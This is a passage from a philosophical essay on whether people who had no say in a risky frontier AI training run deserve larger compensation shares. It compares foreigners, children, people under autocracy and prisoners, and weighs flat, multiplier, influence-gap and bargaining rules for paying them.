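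### Citizens of countries that build no frontier AI

B has the simplest case for a larger share. B is an adult, did nothing to forfeit a say and, unlike D, won't gain one just by growing older. B also doesn't have to claim membership of A's country. In Gray's *Two Complaints about Undemocratic Exclusion*, the complaint of domination does not depend on citizenship, and an AI company can endanger B whatever B's nationality.

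A critic could answer that B's exclusion is ordinary, since every country makes decisions that endanger foreigners and none lets all of them vote. Suppose B is French. France has nuclear weapons and dozens of reactors, and Americans have no vote on either, so A could complain about B's government much as B complains about A's. Their complaints might cancel out, as those of two drivers who endanger each other do, but only if the risks in each direction are about the same size. That may not be true of France and the United States, and the argument fails if B lives in Chad, which exposes Americans to almost no danger.

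France and Chad also differ in how much they can influence AI, so it matters whether the addition follows nationality or actual influence. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, but its government can stop the Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, from exporting them. About 13 million Dutch voters share that influence, while A shares the American government's influence with about 245 million people. A Dutch voter might therefore have as much effective say over frontier AI as A does. If the addition followed nationality, the Dutch voter would still receive as much as someone in Chad.

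Influence is the better basis, because B's complaint is about lacking it. But influence is hard to measure, and governments would have a reason to hide it or even avoid it. If citizens lost money whenever their country joined a negotiation, a poor country's government might prefer to stay away. The fund should therefore count the influence a government could have used, since having a say means having the opportunity to influence decisions. Sorting countries into a few broad groups would probably be accurate enough.

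### What children stand to lose

Part of D's case for a larger share would remain even if D had a vote. The four-person example assumed that everyone stood to lose the same amount, but if the loss is early death, D has more to lose. Suppose A is 45 and can expect another 36 years of life, while D can expect another 72. On a simple count of years, D's loss is twice A's, so D's base share is 20 instead of 10. Any addition for lacking a say would come on top of that.

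Leaving children out of politics can also make them less safe. In *Neither Seen nor Heard*, Cohen counts damage from chemicals that are unsafe for developing bodies among the harms of excluding children from much of citizenship. This is less of a worry with a global catastrophe, because the adults who set the safety limits are in danger too. But adults and children may want different limits. A 75-year-old with heart disease might accept a risky rush towards medical AI because, after a ten-year delay, it would arrive too late to help them, while a child like D could wait.

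Parents can vote with their children in mind, but a parent of four has only one ballot for five people. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) would let parents cast extra votes on their children's behalf, treating children without parents as a special case. Stephanopoulos, in *Give Young Adults the Vote*, agrees with them that excluding children distorts policy but doubts that proxy votes would correct it enough. Parents today are, on average, substantially more conservative than their children, so many would vote for policies their children oppose.

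### Does the exclusion even out over a lifetime?

Gosseries, in a chapter of Bowman's collection, sets out a defence of the voting age on which excluding the young is fair if it creates no inequality between complete lives. A voting age may seem to meet this condition, since every adult was once a child. Umbers (2017), in *The Institutions of Democracy*, objects that this does not explain why only children may be excluded. By the same reasoning, a country could deny the vote to everyone under 45, since everybody is under 45 for a time.

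The defence also requires people to live long enough to get their turn. Gosseries points out that rules that disadvantage the young leave people who die early worse off over their lives. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, imagines two men, Art and Bart, who each get 100 votes to spread over a lifetime. Bart lives through four elections and casts 25 votes in each, while Art lives through five and casts 20 in each. If they had one vote per election instead, as in ordinary democracies, Art would end up with more voting power than Bart just because he lived longer.

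In an extreme case, if a catastrophe killed everyone three years from now, D would die at 12 without having voted, while A would have had 30 years of elections.

Gosseries replies to the general worry about short lives that someone who dies at 60 does not lose out by missing food aid at 70, because the dead don't need food. If votes exist to protect people from harmful decisions, the dead don't need votes either. But this reply works only if people received the aid whenever they needed it while they were alive, and D needs protection at nine. Promising D a vote at 18 doesn't meet that need, just as promising meals in nine years doesn't feed a hungry child, who may starve before then.

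However, D collects a share of AI's gains only if no such catastrophe happens, and in that case D grows up and votes. Before the run, D had a 1% chance of losing about 63 years as a voter, an expected loss of less than eight months, compared with about four months for A. A 1% risk of early death therefore weakens the lifetime argument only slightly.

A bigger problem for the lifetime argument is that some decisions are made only once. Countries set school budgets every year, so each generation eventually gets to vote on them, but the training runs of 2027 won't be repeated. Today's adults can influence them a little and D can't, and D's votes in the 2040s will not make up for that. Angell argues similarly that young people's votes should carry more weight, because each parliament narrows the choices of later ones and the young live with the results for longest.

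### Can a justified exclusion ground a claim?

Most writers who want younger voters would still not give D a vote. Umbers argues for a voting age of about 12. Angell would give votes only to people who can live an autonomous life, and he thinks many 15-year-olds can. Brando rejects any age threshold but allows that political incompetence might justify leaving children out.

If Umbers is right, excluding D's 13-year-old sister is an injustice, although excluding D is not. Umbers borrows an example from Goodin and Lau in which 100 million adults each have a 52% chance of choosing the better of two options. If 20 million children joined them, the average would fall below 50% only if each child's chance was below 40%, which is worse than guessing at random. Teenagers can also be interested in voting. In Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, 75% of 16- and 17-year-olds voted, compared with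 54% of people aged 18 to 24.

D could still have a claim, because even a justified act can leave someone with a loss. A government that quarantines a traveller during an epidemic may be right to do so and still owe the traveller lost wages. But D mainly loses protection by not voting, and if the run is more dangerous as a result, the base share rises to match. D is owed an addition only if D went without something D was entitled to.

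A child's say would most plausibly come through a representative. When a nine-year-old inherits a house, the law appoints someone to manage it because the child is too young. If nobody had the job of speaking for children when the company decided on the run, D has a complaint that does not depend on a right to vote. Umbers doubts that votes would make democracies more responsive to adults with cognitive disabilities, and similarly suggests a citizens' assembly to consider their interests.

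Adults may also lose their justification for excluding children from politics. Gheaus (2023), in *Let Them Be Children?*, discusses the view that childhood has special goods, such as carefreeness and unstructured time, whose loss can't be fully made up for in adulthood. Voting responsibly could crowd these out, which is a reason to spare children from it. But Gheaus argues that older children have a stronger interest in voting when many adults neglect their duties to future generations. Adults who take grave risks with children's lives can hardly justify the exclusion as a way to keep children carefree.

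None of these writers proposes paying children for votes they didn't have. Their arguments better support letting teenagers vote earlier and giving D a representative. Money is a reasonable substitute for a say only in runs that companies have already carried out.

### People under autocracy

C is the clearest victim of the three, because C is an adult whose government makes binding laws and refuses C a real vote. But C's rulers are responsible for that, so it isn't obvious why an AI developer should compensate C for it.

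If C's country became a democracy, C would be in A's position, able to vote for people who have authority over training runs. The same change would only put an adult in an autocracy that builds no frontier AI in B's position. Most of the world's people live under autocracy, but for most of them it is not the main reason they have so little say over AI, because they would have little even with free elections. Their claim against a foreign developer is about as strong as B's.

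If C's government directs the developer in C's country, it silenced C and then helped make the decision that endangered C, so it owes C whatever a missing say is worth. But a company in California did not take C's vote away, and C would have had no vote in California anyway, so C has the same claim against that company as B does.

The harder case is a company that did not silence C but gains from C's silence. Zimmermann (2019) describes a similar case in *Criminal Disenfranchisement and the Concept of Political Wrongdoing*. Kate is running for mayor and learns that one opponent, Jane, is plotting to murder another, Mary. Kate warns nobody because she hopes to benefit. Zimmermann counts Kate as a wrongdoer because she might have prevented the murder if she had not intended to benefit from it. Zimmermann also cites Robert Fullinwider's view that it is wrong to seek out benefits from other people's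 wrongdoing, but not to receive them unavoidably.

By Fullinwider's standard, a company does wrong if it moves its riskiest runs to C's country because nobody there can vote out the officials who license them. It is using C's exclusion, which seems enough for it to owe C something. A company that started in C's country and meets less opposition than it would in a democracy has not sought the benefit. It may have a duty to help end the exclusion, much as Beckman thinks voters do when they gain from other people's lack of a vote, but that is a weaker reason to pay C. Zimmermann's test would excuse more companies, because C's rulers would usually have silenced C regardless of what any company hoped to gain.

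Paying C more than B from an international fund would also give governments an incentive to mistreat their citizens. The worse a government treated them, the more money they would receive from abroad, which the government could then tax. But if C gets nothing extra, C loses out because of what its rulers did. A reasonable compromise is that the fund gives C the same addition as B and C's own government owes the rest, though it may never pay.

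### Prisoners and resident non-citizens

If an exclusion is just, there is no wrong for a larger share to repair. This matters a great deal for prisoners. Zimmermann reports that 6.1 million US citizens could not vote in November 2016 because of criminal convictions. In Florida, Kentucky, Tennessee and Virginia, the bans covered more than one in five African Americans. Florida made 1.4 million people eligible to vote again in January 2019.

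Zimmermann presumes that everyone should have the vote and would take it away only temporarily, and only for political wrongdoing such as rigging an election or bribing a public official. Murder also wrongs the public, but it is wrong mainly because of what it does to the victim, whereas bribing a prosecutor to cover up the murder is wrong mainly because it undermines institutions that democracy depends on.

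Suppose a murderer and a vote-rigger are in prison in A's country, and both face the 1% risk. Both should receive the base share, because the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is not part of either sentence. On Zimmermann's view, taking away the murderer's vote was unjust, so the murderer may also have a claim to an addition. The vote-rigger has no such claim, because losing the vote is part of his punishment and paying him for it would undo that part.

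The murderer's addition would be small, since a vote would have given him only A's slight influence. Some people would say he should get nothing, because he could have kept his vote by obeying the law. But that reasoning would excuse any avoidable punishment, however unfair.

Resident non-citizens have done nothing to lose a vote. López-Guerra's *Democracy and Disenfranchisement* lists them with minors and offenders among the groups whose exclusion is controversial. A nurse from Manila who has lived in California for ten years obeys the same laws and pays the same taxes as A, so the all-subjected principle gives her a better claim to a vote on American AI law than B has. But she may be able to vote in the Philippines, and perhaps to become an American citizen. A short wait before newcomers can vote is much easier to defend than a permanent bar.

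Gosseries assumes that such waiting periods exist to let newcomers gain experience of local life. He argues that how long people will stay matters more than how long they have already been there, partly because a vote protects people from future decisions. Neither past nor future residence matters much for catastrophic risk. Knowing California's schools doesn't help anyone judge a training run, and a global catastrophe would endanger the nurse as much in Manila as in Los Angeles.

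### People who lost, stayed at home or would have agreed

If A's country had held a referendum on the run, people who voted against it and lost would have had a say, so they would have no claim to an addition. Paying them would also be unworkable, because anyone could vote against the run in the hope of collecting if it went ahead, and with a secret ballot the fund could not tell who had really opposed it.

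The best case for an exception concerns people who never had a chance of getting what they wanted. If every serious candidate would let the run go ahead, A cannot stop it by choosing between them. Angell considers a small minority whose interests the two main parties ignore equally. As a possible solution, he mentions comparing the options on the ballot with what people are morally entitled to. By that standard, an election can fail people who are free to vote in it. Their position is then closer to B's, though they can still stand for office or try to persuade other voters.

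People who could easily have voted but stayed at home have no claim either, and giving them a larger share would reward people for abstaining. They would have a claim if the nearest polling station had been a day's walk away, because they would then have lacked a real opportunity to vote.

It is harder to decide whether people who would have approved the run should get an addition. Ines lives in Nigeria and has a cancer that doctors can't cure. Nobody asked her about the run, but she would have agreed to it at once. She got the decision she wanted, which may be a reason to give her no addition. Courts have disagreed about similar cases. The Chicago pupils could recover only a dollar if a hearing would have changed nothing, but Daaka received 15,000 shekels even though she would almost certainly have agreed to the biopsy.

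Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* separates two concerns that help explain the disagreement. Sovereignty is having the decision be one's own to make. Non-alienation is living in line with what one deeply cares about. If doctors treat an unconscious patient as she would have wanted, her life stays in line with her values, so the consent she would have given matters, even though she did not make the decision. Similarly, the run fits Ines's values, but the company decided without her, just as it decided without B.

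If she had a right to share in that decision, her complaint is as strong as B's. Gray's technocrat wrongs her constituents in the same way, even though they would have deferred to her.

The answer is different under the argument from lost bargains, where it depends on the terms each person would have accepted. If Ines would have agreed for nothing, she lost no payment. Someone who would have agreed for 30 units but received 10 has lost 20, even though they too would have approved the run.

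So would-be approvers can have a claim to an addition. They have none if a say matters only for its results, but then B has none either. They also have none if a say matters only for keeping people's lives in line with their values. In that case B could claim an addition if B opposed the run, but so could A.

A fund could not reliably identify the people who would have approved. If people lost money by saying they would have agreed, many would say they would have refused. After a run that went well, others might sincerely but wrongly believe they would have supported it. People can also approve because they have few alternatives. Enoch discusses this problem in a later article on adaptive preferences, which people form to fit what they can get. Someone who has never been able to influence a powerful company may welcome its plans partly because she has learned not to expect a choice.

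### Ranking the four claims

The table ranks A, B, C and D by their claims to an addition, ignoring the base share and who would have to pay.

| What matters about a missing say | Strongest claim first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | C, B, A; D is uncertain | C cannot check the company or the government that could restrain it |
| Usurpation | C, B, A, D | C's rulers claim to decide for C, while D is too young to make the decision |
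| Lower standing | C, B, then A and D equally | C's rulers deny C a vote that other adults have, while everyone is a child for a time |
| Less protection | No additions | The base share already covers the danger |
| A lost bargain | B and C equally, then A and D equally | A's government could in principle have bargained for A and D |
| Too little influence for what is at stake | D, then B and C equally, then A | D has the most years to lose and no vote |

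C is first or joint first in four of the six rows. But C is ahead of B mostly because of what C's own government did, so a foreign developer should usually give C and B the same addition.

D's rank varies the most. D ranks first if influence should match what people stand to lose, and last if the wrong is taking over a judgement people are entitled to make for themselves. A fund could avoid part of this dispute by raising D's base share to reflect the extra years D could lose. That would give D more than A even if being denied a say adds nothing to a person's share.

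## How a missing say could be weighted in the shares

Someone who agrees that B should get more than A still has to decide how much more. At least four rules could set the amount, and each fits a different view of why leaving B out is wrong.

In the formulas, *b* is the base share, which is 10 units for each of our four people. The other numbers are arbitrary, but with them each rule gives 5 extra units to an adult who had no influence.

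| Rule | Share of someone without a say | Who might support it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat addition | *b* + 5 | Someone who thinks being left out is a separate wrong, equal for everyone |
| Multiplier | 1.5 × *b* | Someone who thinks a missing say makes an imposed risk worse |
| Influence gap | *b* + 5 × (*w* − *a*) | Someone who thinks people's influence should match their stake |
| Share of the gain | *b* + *g* ÷ 8 | Someone who thinks B lost a chance to bargain |

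In the influence-gap rule, *w* is the influence a person's stake warrants and *a* is the influence they had. Both are measured in equal shares, each one eight-billionth of all the influence over the training run. The addition can't fall below zero. In the last rule, *g* is what the developer and an exposed person would have gained between them from a deal, which is 50 − 10 = 40. The rule uses an eighth of *g*, far less than an equal split, because the two might never have reached a deal.

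The influence-gap rule also needs an estimate of how much influence each person had. Suppose the US government has 1% of the influence over the run, the company has nearly all the rest, and 245 million eligible voters share the government's part equally. A then has about 0.33 of an equal share. Suppose also that B has 0.1 of an equal share, through a government that can set conditions for selling the model, that C and D have none, and that A's government could have bargained for both A and D.

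| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat addition | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Multiplier | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Influence gap | 13.3 | 14.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Share of the gain | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

The flat addition and the multiplier depend on a yes-or-no judgment of whether someone has a say, so A counts as having one and B does not, although the difference between them is small. The influence-gap rule avoids this judgment and leaves B only 1.2 units ahead of A.

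D's share changes the most if stakes depend on years of life. D then has twice as much to lose as A, so D's base share is 20. The flat addition raises it to 25, and the multiplier raises it to 30. The influence-gap rule also gives 30, because D's stake now warrants two equal shares of influence. The share of the gain leaves D at 20.

### When the risk or the profit changes

The rules come apart further when the run itself is different. The table shows B's total in four cases.

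| Rule | Original run | Risk of 2% | Run worth 100 to the developer | Same risk and value spread over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat addition | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| Multiplier | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Influence gap | 14.5 | 24.5 | 14.5 | 55 |
| Share of the gain | 15 | 23.8 | 21.3 | 15 |

The last column shows a serious problem for the flat addition. A company that trains one model in ten stages might owe B ten additions or one, depending on what counts as a decision. It could also owe less by making fewer, larger decisions, which would give people fewer chances to object. A flat addition also needs a threshold, because otherwise someone who throws a frisbee near strangers would owe each of them 5 units.

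The multiplier has none of these problems. It adds half of the base share, so a tiny base share grows by very little, and Hugo, whom the company planned to endanger but didn't, gets nothing. This fits the view that a missing say makes an imposed risk worse, which seems the better basis for payment. But the multiplier must be the only adjustment for the missing say, or B is paid twice for the same complaint. Anyone who thinks a pure risk earns no payment would also need one of the other rules to pay for a missing say, since 1.5 × 0 is 0.

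The share of the gain falls as the danger rises, because a more dangerous run leaves less to divide. At a 2% risk, B's addition is only 3.8. This decline makes sense if the addition makes up for a lost bargain, but it would be strange if the addition were a response to a wrong.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

The influence-gap rule has the most support in democratic theory. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They think equal votes are right for national elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. When stakes are very unequal, equal power lets people who are barely affected overrule those with the most to lose, which they consider disrespectful. If everyone had an equal vote on everything, people would have equal but little autonomy, because others would control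 so much of their lives.

They also prove that weighted votes can lead to better decisions. Suppose two people would each gain 1 unit from a run and a third would lose 5. The run wins an ordinary vote by two to one, but loses by five to two if votes count in proportion to stakes. Losing is the better result, since the run would cause a net loss of 3 units. The proof assumes that people vote according to their interests and that someone can measure their stakes.

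Angell and Huseby give a similar formula, in which the weight of a person's vote is their stake divided by the sum of everyone's stakes. If eight billion people had equal stakes, each would warrant one eight-billionth of the influence.

That is so little that A may already have enough. Once the government has about 3% of the influence over the run (245 million ÷ 8 billion), A's part of it amounts to one equal share. If Congress passed a law that gave the government 10%, A would have more than three times what A's stake warrants and would get no addition, even though A still couldn't stop a run. The formula sets how influence should be divided between people, and it doesn't guarantee anyone a noticeable amount. Someone who thinks A has almost no say must be using a different standard, such as a real chance of changing the outcome. A and B both fall far short of that standard, so their additions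 should be nearly equal.

In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren discusses the worry that each person's say becomes infinitesimal as the group grows. He answers that votes are only one kind of power, and that people can also have legal standing, advocacy groups to represent them, or the ability to protest. If a court could stop a run, legal standing could give B far more influence over it than a vote would.

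Another dispute is whether influence over other decisions should count. Goodin and Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby think this would penalise a French voter merely because France is powerful. In their example, Albert from France and Brita from Sweden both fall in love with Australians and start to care about Australian border rules. Under Goodin and Tanasoca's scheme, Albert would get a smaller vote on those rules than Brita, although they matter just as much to him. Angell and Huseby would judge each decision separately, so a B from France would have the same claim over AI as a B from Chad with equally little influence over it.

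Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also let the measure of stakes give priority to people who are worse off than justice requires. A farm worker in Chad would then warrant more influence over the run than a banker in Zurich, and would get a larger addition. If additions instead matched the price each would have accepted, the banker would get the larger one. Angell and Huseby object that being badly off is different from being strongly affected. The objection seems right, and a fund meant to help poor people could do so openly.

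Brighouse and Fleurbaey want trustees to hold the power of people who can't yet use it, such as children. On the main political questions, they would spread children's representation over the whole electorate instead of giving it to parents. A and other voters may then already hold D's influence in trust. If so, D's gap is about as large as A's, and D should get roughly 13.3. But this only works if voters consider children when they vote.

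None of these writers proposes paying people for influence they lacked. Their theories give a way to measure B's gap but no way to convert influence into money, so the 5 in the formula has to come from somewhere else.

### When nearly everyone lacks a say

Almost everyone is in B's position or close to it, and this matters more than the choice of rule. Suppose 10,000 people share a fixed fund of 100,000 units, and only one of them had a say. Equal shares would be 10 units each. With a multiplier of 1.5, the person who had a say gets one part and everyone else gets one and a half. That makes 14,999.5 parts of about 6.667 units each.

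The person with a say therefore gets 6.667 units, a third less than an equal share. Each of the others gets 10.0003, which is about 0.003% more. Their increase is so small because it can only come from the 3.33 units the one person gives up, which are divided among 9,999 people.

If the payment is an open-ended debt instead, each of the 9,999 gets 15 and the one person still gets 10. The bill rises by nearly half, from 100,000 units to 149,995.

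| People without a say | Fixed fund: each of them gets | Fixed fund: each person with a say gets | Open-ended debt: total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 8 | Up 25% |
| 97% | 10.1 | 6.7 | Up 48.5% |
| 99.99% | 10.0003 | 6.67 | Up almost 50% |

The middle row is closest to the real world if American voters count as having a say. In the Windfall Clause example, an equal share is about $49. The multiplier would give people without a say 49 cents more than that and American voters about $16 less.

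This is hard to defend. A faced a danger worth 10 units but would get only 6.7 because the company failed to consult B. A better fund would pay everyone the base share first and use only what was left to add to the shares of people who lacked a say. If the fund for 10,000 people held 120,000 units and 97% of those people lacked a say, A would get 10 and B about 12.1. If the fund held only 100,000, nothing would be left for additions.

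When the debt is open-ended, paying A less than B saves very little. Suppose eight billion people are exposed and 97% of them have no say. Paying those without a say 15 units each and the rest 10 costs 118.8 billion units. Paying everyone 15 costs 120 billion, about 1% more. If sorting the world's population by influence costs more than the 1.2 billion difference, the cheapest way to give B the right amount is to give A the same.

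### What people will pay for control

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment designed to measure how much people value making their own decisions, apart from getting a better result. One player could make a decision that affected both players' earnings or delegate it to the other. This player stated the minimum effort they would require from the other player before delegating. At that minimum, keeping control and delegating should have been equally attractive. The experimenters later turned the two options into ordinary lotteries and asked the players what each was worth. Most players valued the lottery that matched delegation more highly, so they had been giving up money to keep control.

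In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants looked briefly at logic questions and estimated how likely they were to answer their own correctly and how likely a partner was to answer the partner's correctly. They then chose whether to stake $20 on one of their own answers or one of their partner's. By their own estimates, they would have earned the most by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they would give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

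Applying those percentages to B's base share would add between 0.8 and 1.5 units instead of 5. But individual premiums varied a lot around the average. Owens, Grossman and Fackler's 2012 working paper, also called *The Control Premium*, reports that the most common premium was zero and that some people preferred to rely on their partner.

A bigger problem is that these participants had a kind of control that B could never have had. Someone who bets on their own answer determines the outcome by answering well or badly. One vote among eight billion would decide the outcome only about once in 110,000 times. If people valued influence in proportion to its effect, a premium of 1.5 units for full control would shrink to about 0.00001 units for a vote.

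People may not value influence that way. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites earlier findings that people refuse to use algorithms that predict much better than they do, unless they can have some small effect on the result. So a little influence can matter to people more than its effect would suggest. But someone who adjusts a forecast does it alone and can see what changed, while a voter in a world referendum would probably never notice any effect from their vote.

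The experiments can't determine what people are owed for being denied a say, because they measure how much people will pay to keep control. Someone who would pay nothing to keep control can still have a complaint if another person takes it away.

### Is an involuntary risk a thousand times worse?

The engineer Chauncey Starr arrived at a much larger number in 1969, when he compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

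Using 1,000 as the multiplier would be absurd, because B would get 10,000 units for a 1% chance of losing 1,000, or ten times the possible loss. Starr's figure also describes how much risk people accept, so at most it supports stricter safety limits for involuntary risks. It can't be used to set the right payment once someone has imposed such a risk.

The figure is weak. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data. His curve for involuntary risks used only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position on the benefit scale was arbitrary. He had put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a person, but another reasonable method gave about $100. When Otway and Cohen fitted new lines to the data, the voluntary and involuntary lines crossed,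 so the ratio between them varied with the level of benefit. They called any numerical ratio speculative, though they agreed that control and the chance to avoid a risk seem to matter.

Psychologists responded to Starr by asking people directly about risks. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues had Americans rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine characteristics of their risks. Two factors, how much people dreaded a risk and how unfamiliar it seemed, accounted for most of the differences. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 people recruited online and found the same two factors, but involuntariness and lack of control contributed more to dread than they had in 1978.

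This suggests that people care whether a risk is voluntary, but it doesn't give a multiplier for B. Dreaded risks also tend to be catastrophic and deadly, so it's hard to tell how much of the dread comes from the risk being involuntary. The survey question was about whether people take on a risk voluntarily, which is different from having a say in it. Farid, for example, voted against the run and lost, so he had a say but faced the danger involuntarily.

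A more useful experiment would ask participants to divide a fund between two groups with the same exposure, one that was outvoted and one that was never asked. The results would at least show what people think is fair. For now, no experiment supports a weight of 1.5 over 1.1 or 2, so any fund would have to pick a figure by convention, as courts have done when they awarded flat sums.

### Measuring influence

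Influence is hard to measure even in a simple committee. In an example from Brighouse and Fleurbaey, one member has one vote and three others have two votes each. The member with one vote has a seventh of the votes but no power, because any two of the others have a majority without that vote, and any one of them falls short even with it.

International votes add another difficulty. Suppose a country of one million people and a country of 100 million each send one delegate to a world assembly, and the votes are to be weighted so that every individual has equal influence. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, find that if people's preferences are independent of where they live, weights should follow the square root of population, so the larger country's vote would count ten times as much. But if people in the same country tend to think alike, weights should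 soon become proportional to population, and the larger country's vote would count 100 times as much. B's influence in such an assembly depends on which assumption is right.

Informal influence is even harder to measure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think bribes and manipulation should count against people's fair share of power, but good arguments should not. A safety researcher who uses good reasons to talk a company out of a risky run would therefore not have too much influence, but a donor who bribed the company to cancel it would. They admit they have no practical way to quantify this distinction.

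A fund wouldn't need to measure stakes or influence precisely. Everyone's stake in a global catastrophe is roughly equal, apart from differences such as age, which are easy to check. The fund could sort countries into three bands by influence, adding 0, 2.5 or 5 units to each citizen's share. Placing a country one band too high or too low would change each citizen's share by 2.5 units, a quarter of the base share. That would be unfair but probably tolerable if countries can appeal. Under the multiplier, the same bands would be 1, 1.25 and 1.5.

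### Who gains from keeping people out?

If people receive extra money for having no say, someone may profit from keeping them without one. Who would profit depends on how the fund works.

With an open-ended debt, a developer saves 5 units for every person it includes, so it has the right incentive. But once B gains a say, B loses 5 units on each new run, so B's government has a reason to stay out of negotiations.

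With a fixed fund, the developer pays the same amount whatever it does, so it has no financial reason to include anyone. If 97% of people are excluded, B receives 10.1 units and A receives 6.7. If everyone were included, each would receive 10. B would lose very little by gaining a say, while A's gain would give voters in developer countries a reason to press for B's inclusion, which is a point in favour of an otherwise unfair scheme.

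Counting the influence a government could have used removes most of this temptation, but an independent body would have to judge which offers of influence were genuine. The rule would also penalize people under autocracy, whose rulers might refuse an offer without asking them. They should lose the addition to their share only if they could have voted those rulers out.

### Would heavy charges stop useful projects?

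Suppose a run is worth 12 units per exposed person to the developer. It would expose each of those people to an expected loss of 10 units, but would also give each of them new medicines worth 20, which the developer can't charge for. If the developer owes each person only the base share of 10, it goes ahead and keeps 2. If it owes 15, it cancels the run. Each person then avoids the expected loss of 10 but misses 20 in medicines, and the developer misses 12, so the world is worse off by 22 units per person. This is a version of the problem Bostrom and colleagues raised about laboratories that must pay for all the risks they create but can't charge for all the cures they produce.

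Overreaction is a related danger. In *Risk within Reason* (1990), Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue that society often gives too much weight to risks from frontier technologies, whose size is hard to estimate, and too little to voluntary risks such as driving. They add that spending on precautions is likely to be extravagant when the people who bear a risk don't share the cost of reducing it. B might demand very expensive precautions because B pays for none of them. A large multiplier based on how much people dislike involuntary risks could build the same overreaction into the shares.

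The rules deter projects to different degrees. A share of the gain can't stop a run that is worth more than the base share, because it takes only part of what is left after the base share is paid. In the medicine example, the gain is 12 − 10 = 2 units and an eighth of it is 0.25, so the developer pays 10.25 and goes ahead. But the developer knows far more than anyone else about what a run is worth, and would have a strong incentive to understate it.

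The multiplier rewards safety more than the flat addition does. In the original example, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% saves the developer 7.5 units per person under the multiplier and 5 under the flat addition. The developer can also avoid the whole addition by giving people a real say, which in the medicine example is worth doing if it costs less than 2 units per person. If the people at risk want the medicines, they can then let the run go ahead for the base share alone. So the addition mainly threatens useful projects when consultation is impossible or very expensive. Capping it would protect some of those projects but give less to the people left out.

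### Deciding who comes first

A fund could avoid choosing a multiplier by using the missing say only to break ties. Suppose it can afford only one clinic, and a town in Ohio and a town in Moldova are equally poor, exposed to AI risk and in need of a clinic. The Moldovan town would get it because its residents had less of a say. The fund can defend this choice as long as a missing say counts for something, however little.

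Tie-breaking is unfair in its own way because a small difference in influence decides the whole outcome. A lottery would reduce this unfairness. For example, the Moldovan town could have a 60% chance of getting the clinic and the Ohio town a 40% chance, the same ratio as shares of 15 and 10. But setting the odds again requires a number for how much a missing say should count.

Paying people who had no say before everyone else works badly when they make up most of the recipients. Suppose a fund owes 10 units to each of 10,000 people, 9,700 of whom had no say, but it has only 60,000 units. An equal split gives everyone 6. If the 9,700 are paid first, they get about 6.2 each and the other 300 get nothing. Taking 6 units from each of the 300 to give each of the others about 0.2 more is a poor trade. If the fund is short only for a while, paying the 9,700 first is easier to accept, since the 300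 still get their full amount later.

The tie-breaker is most useful for things a fund can't divide, especially influence over AI. If an international panel with the power to delay training runs has 20 seats, it makes sense to fill them first from countries with no other influence over AI. Unlike an extra 5 units, a seat would give B's country some power over the next run, and A would keep the full base share.
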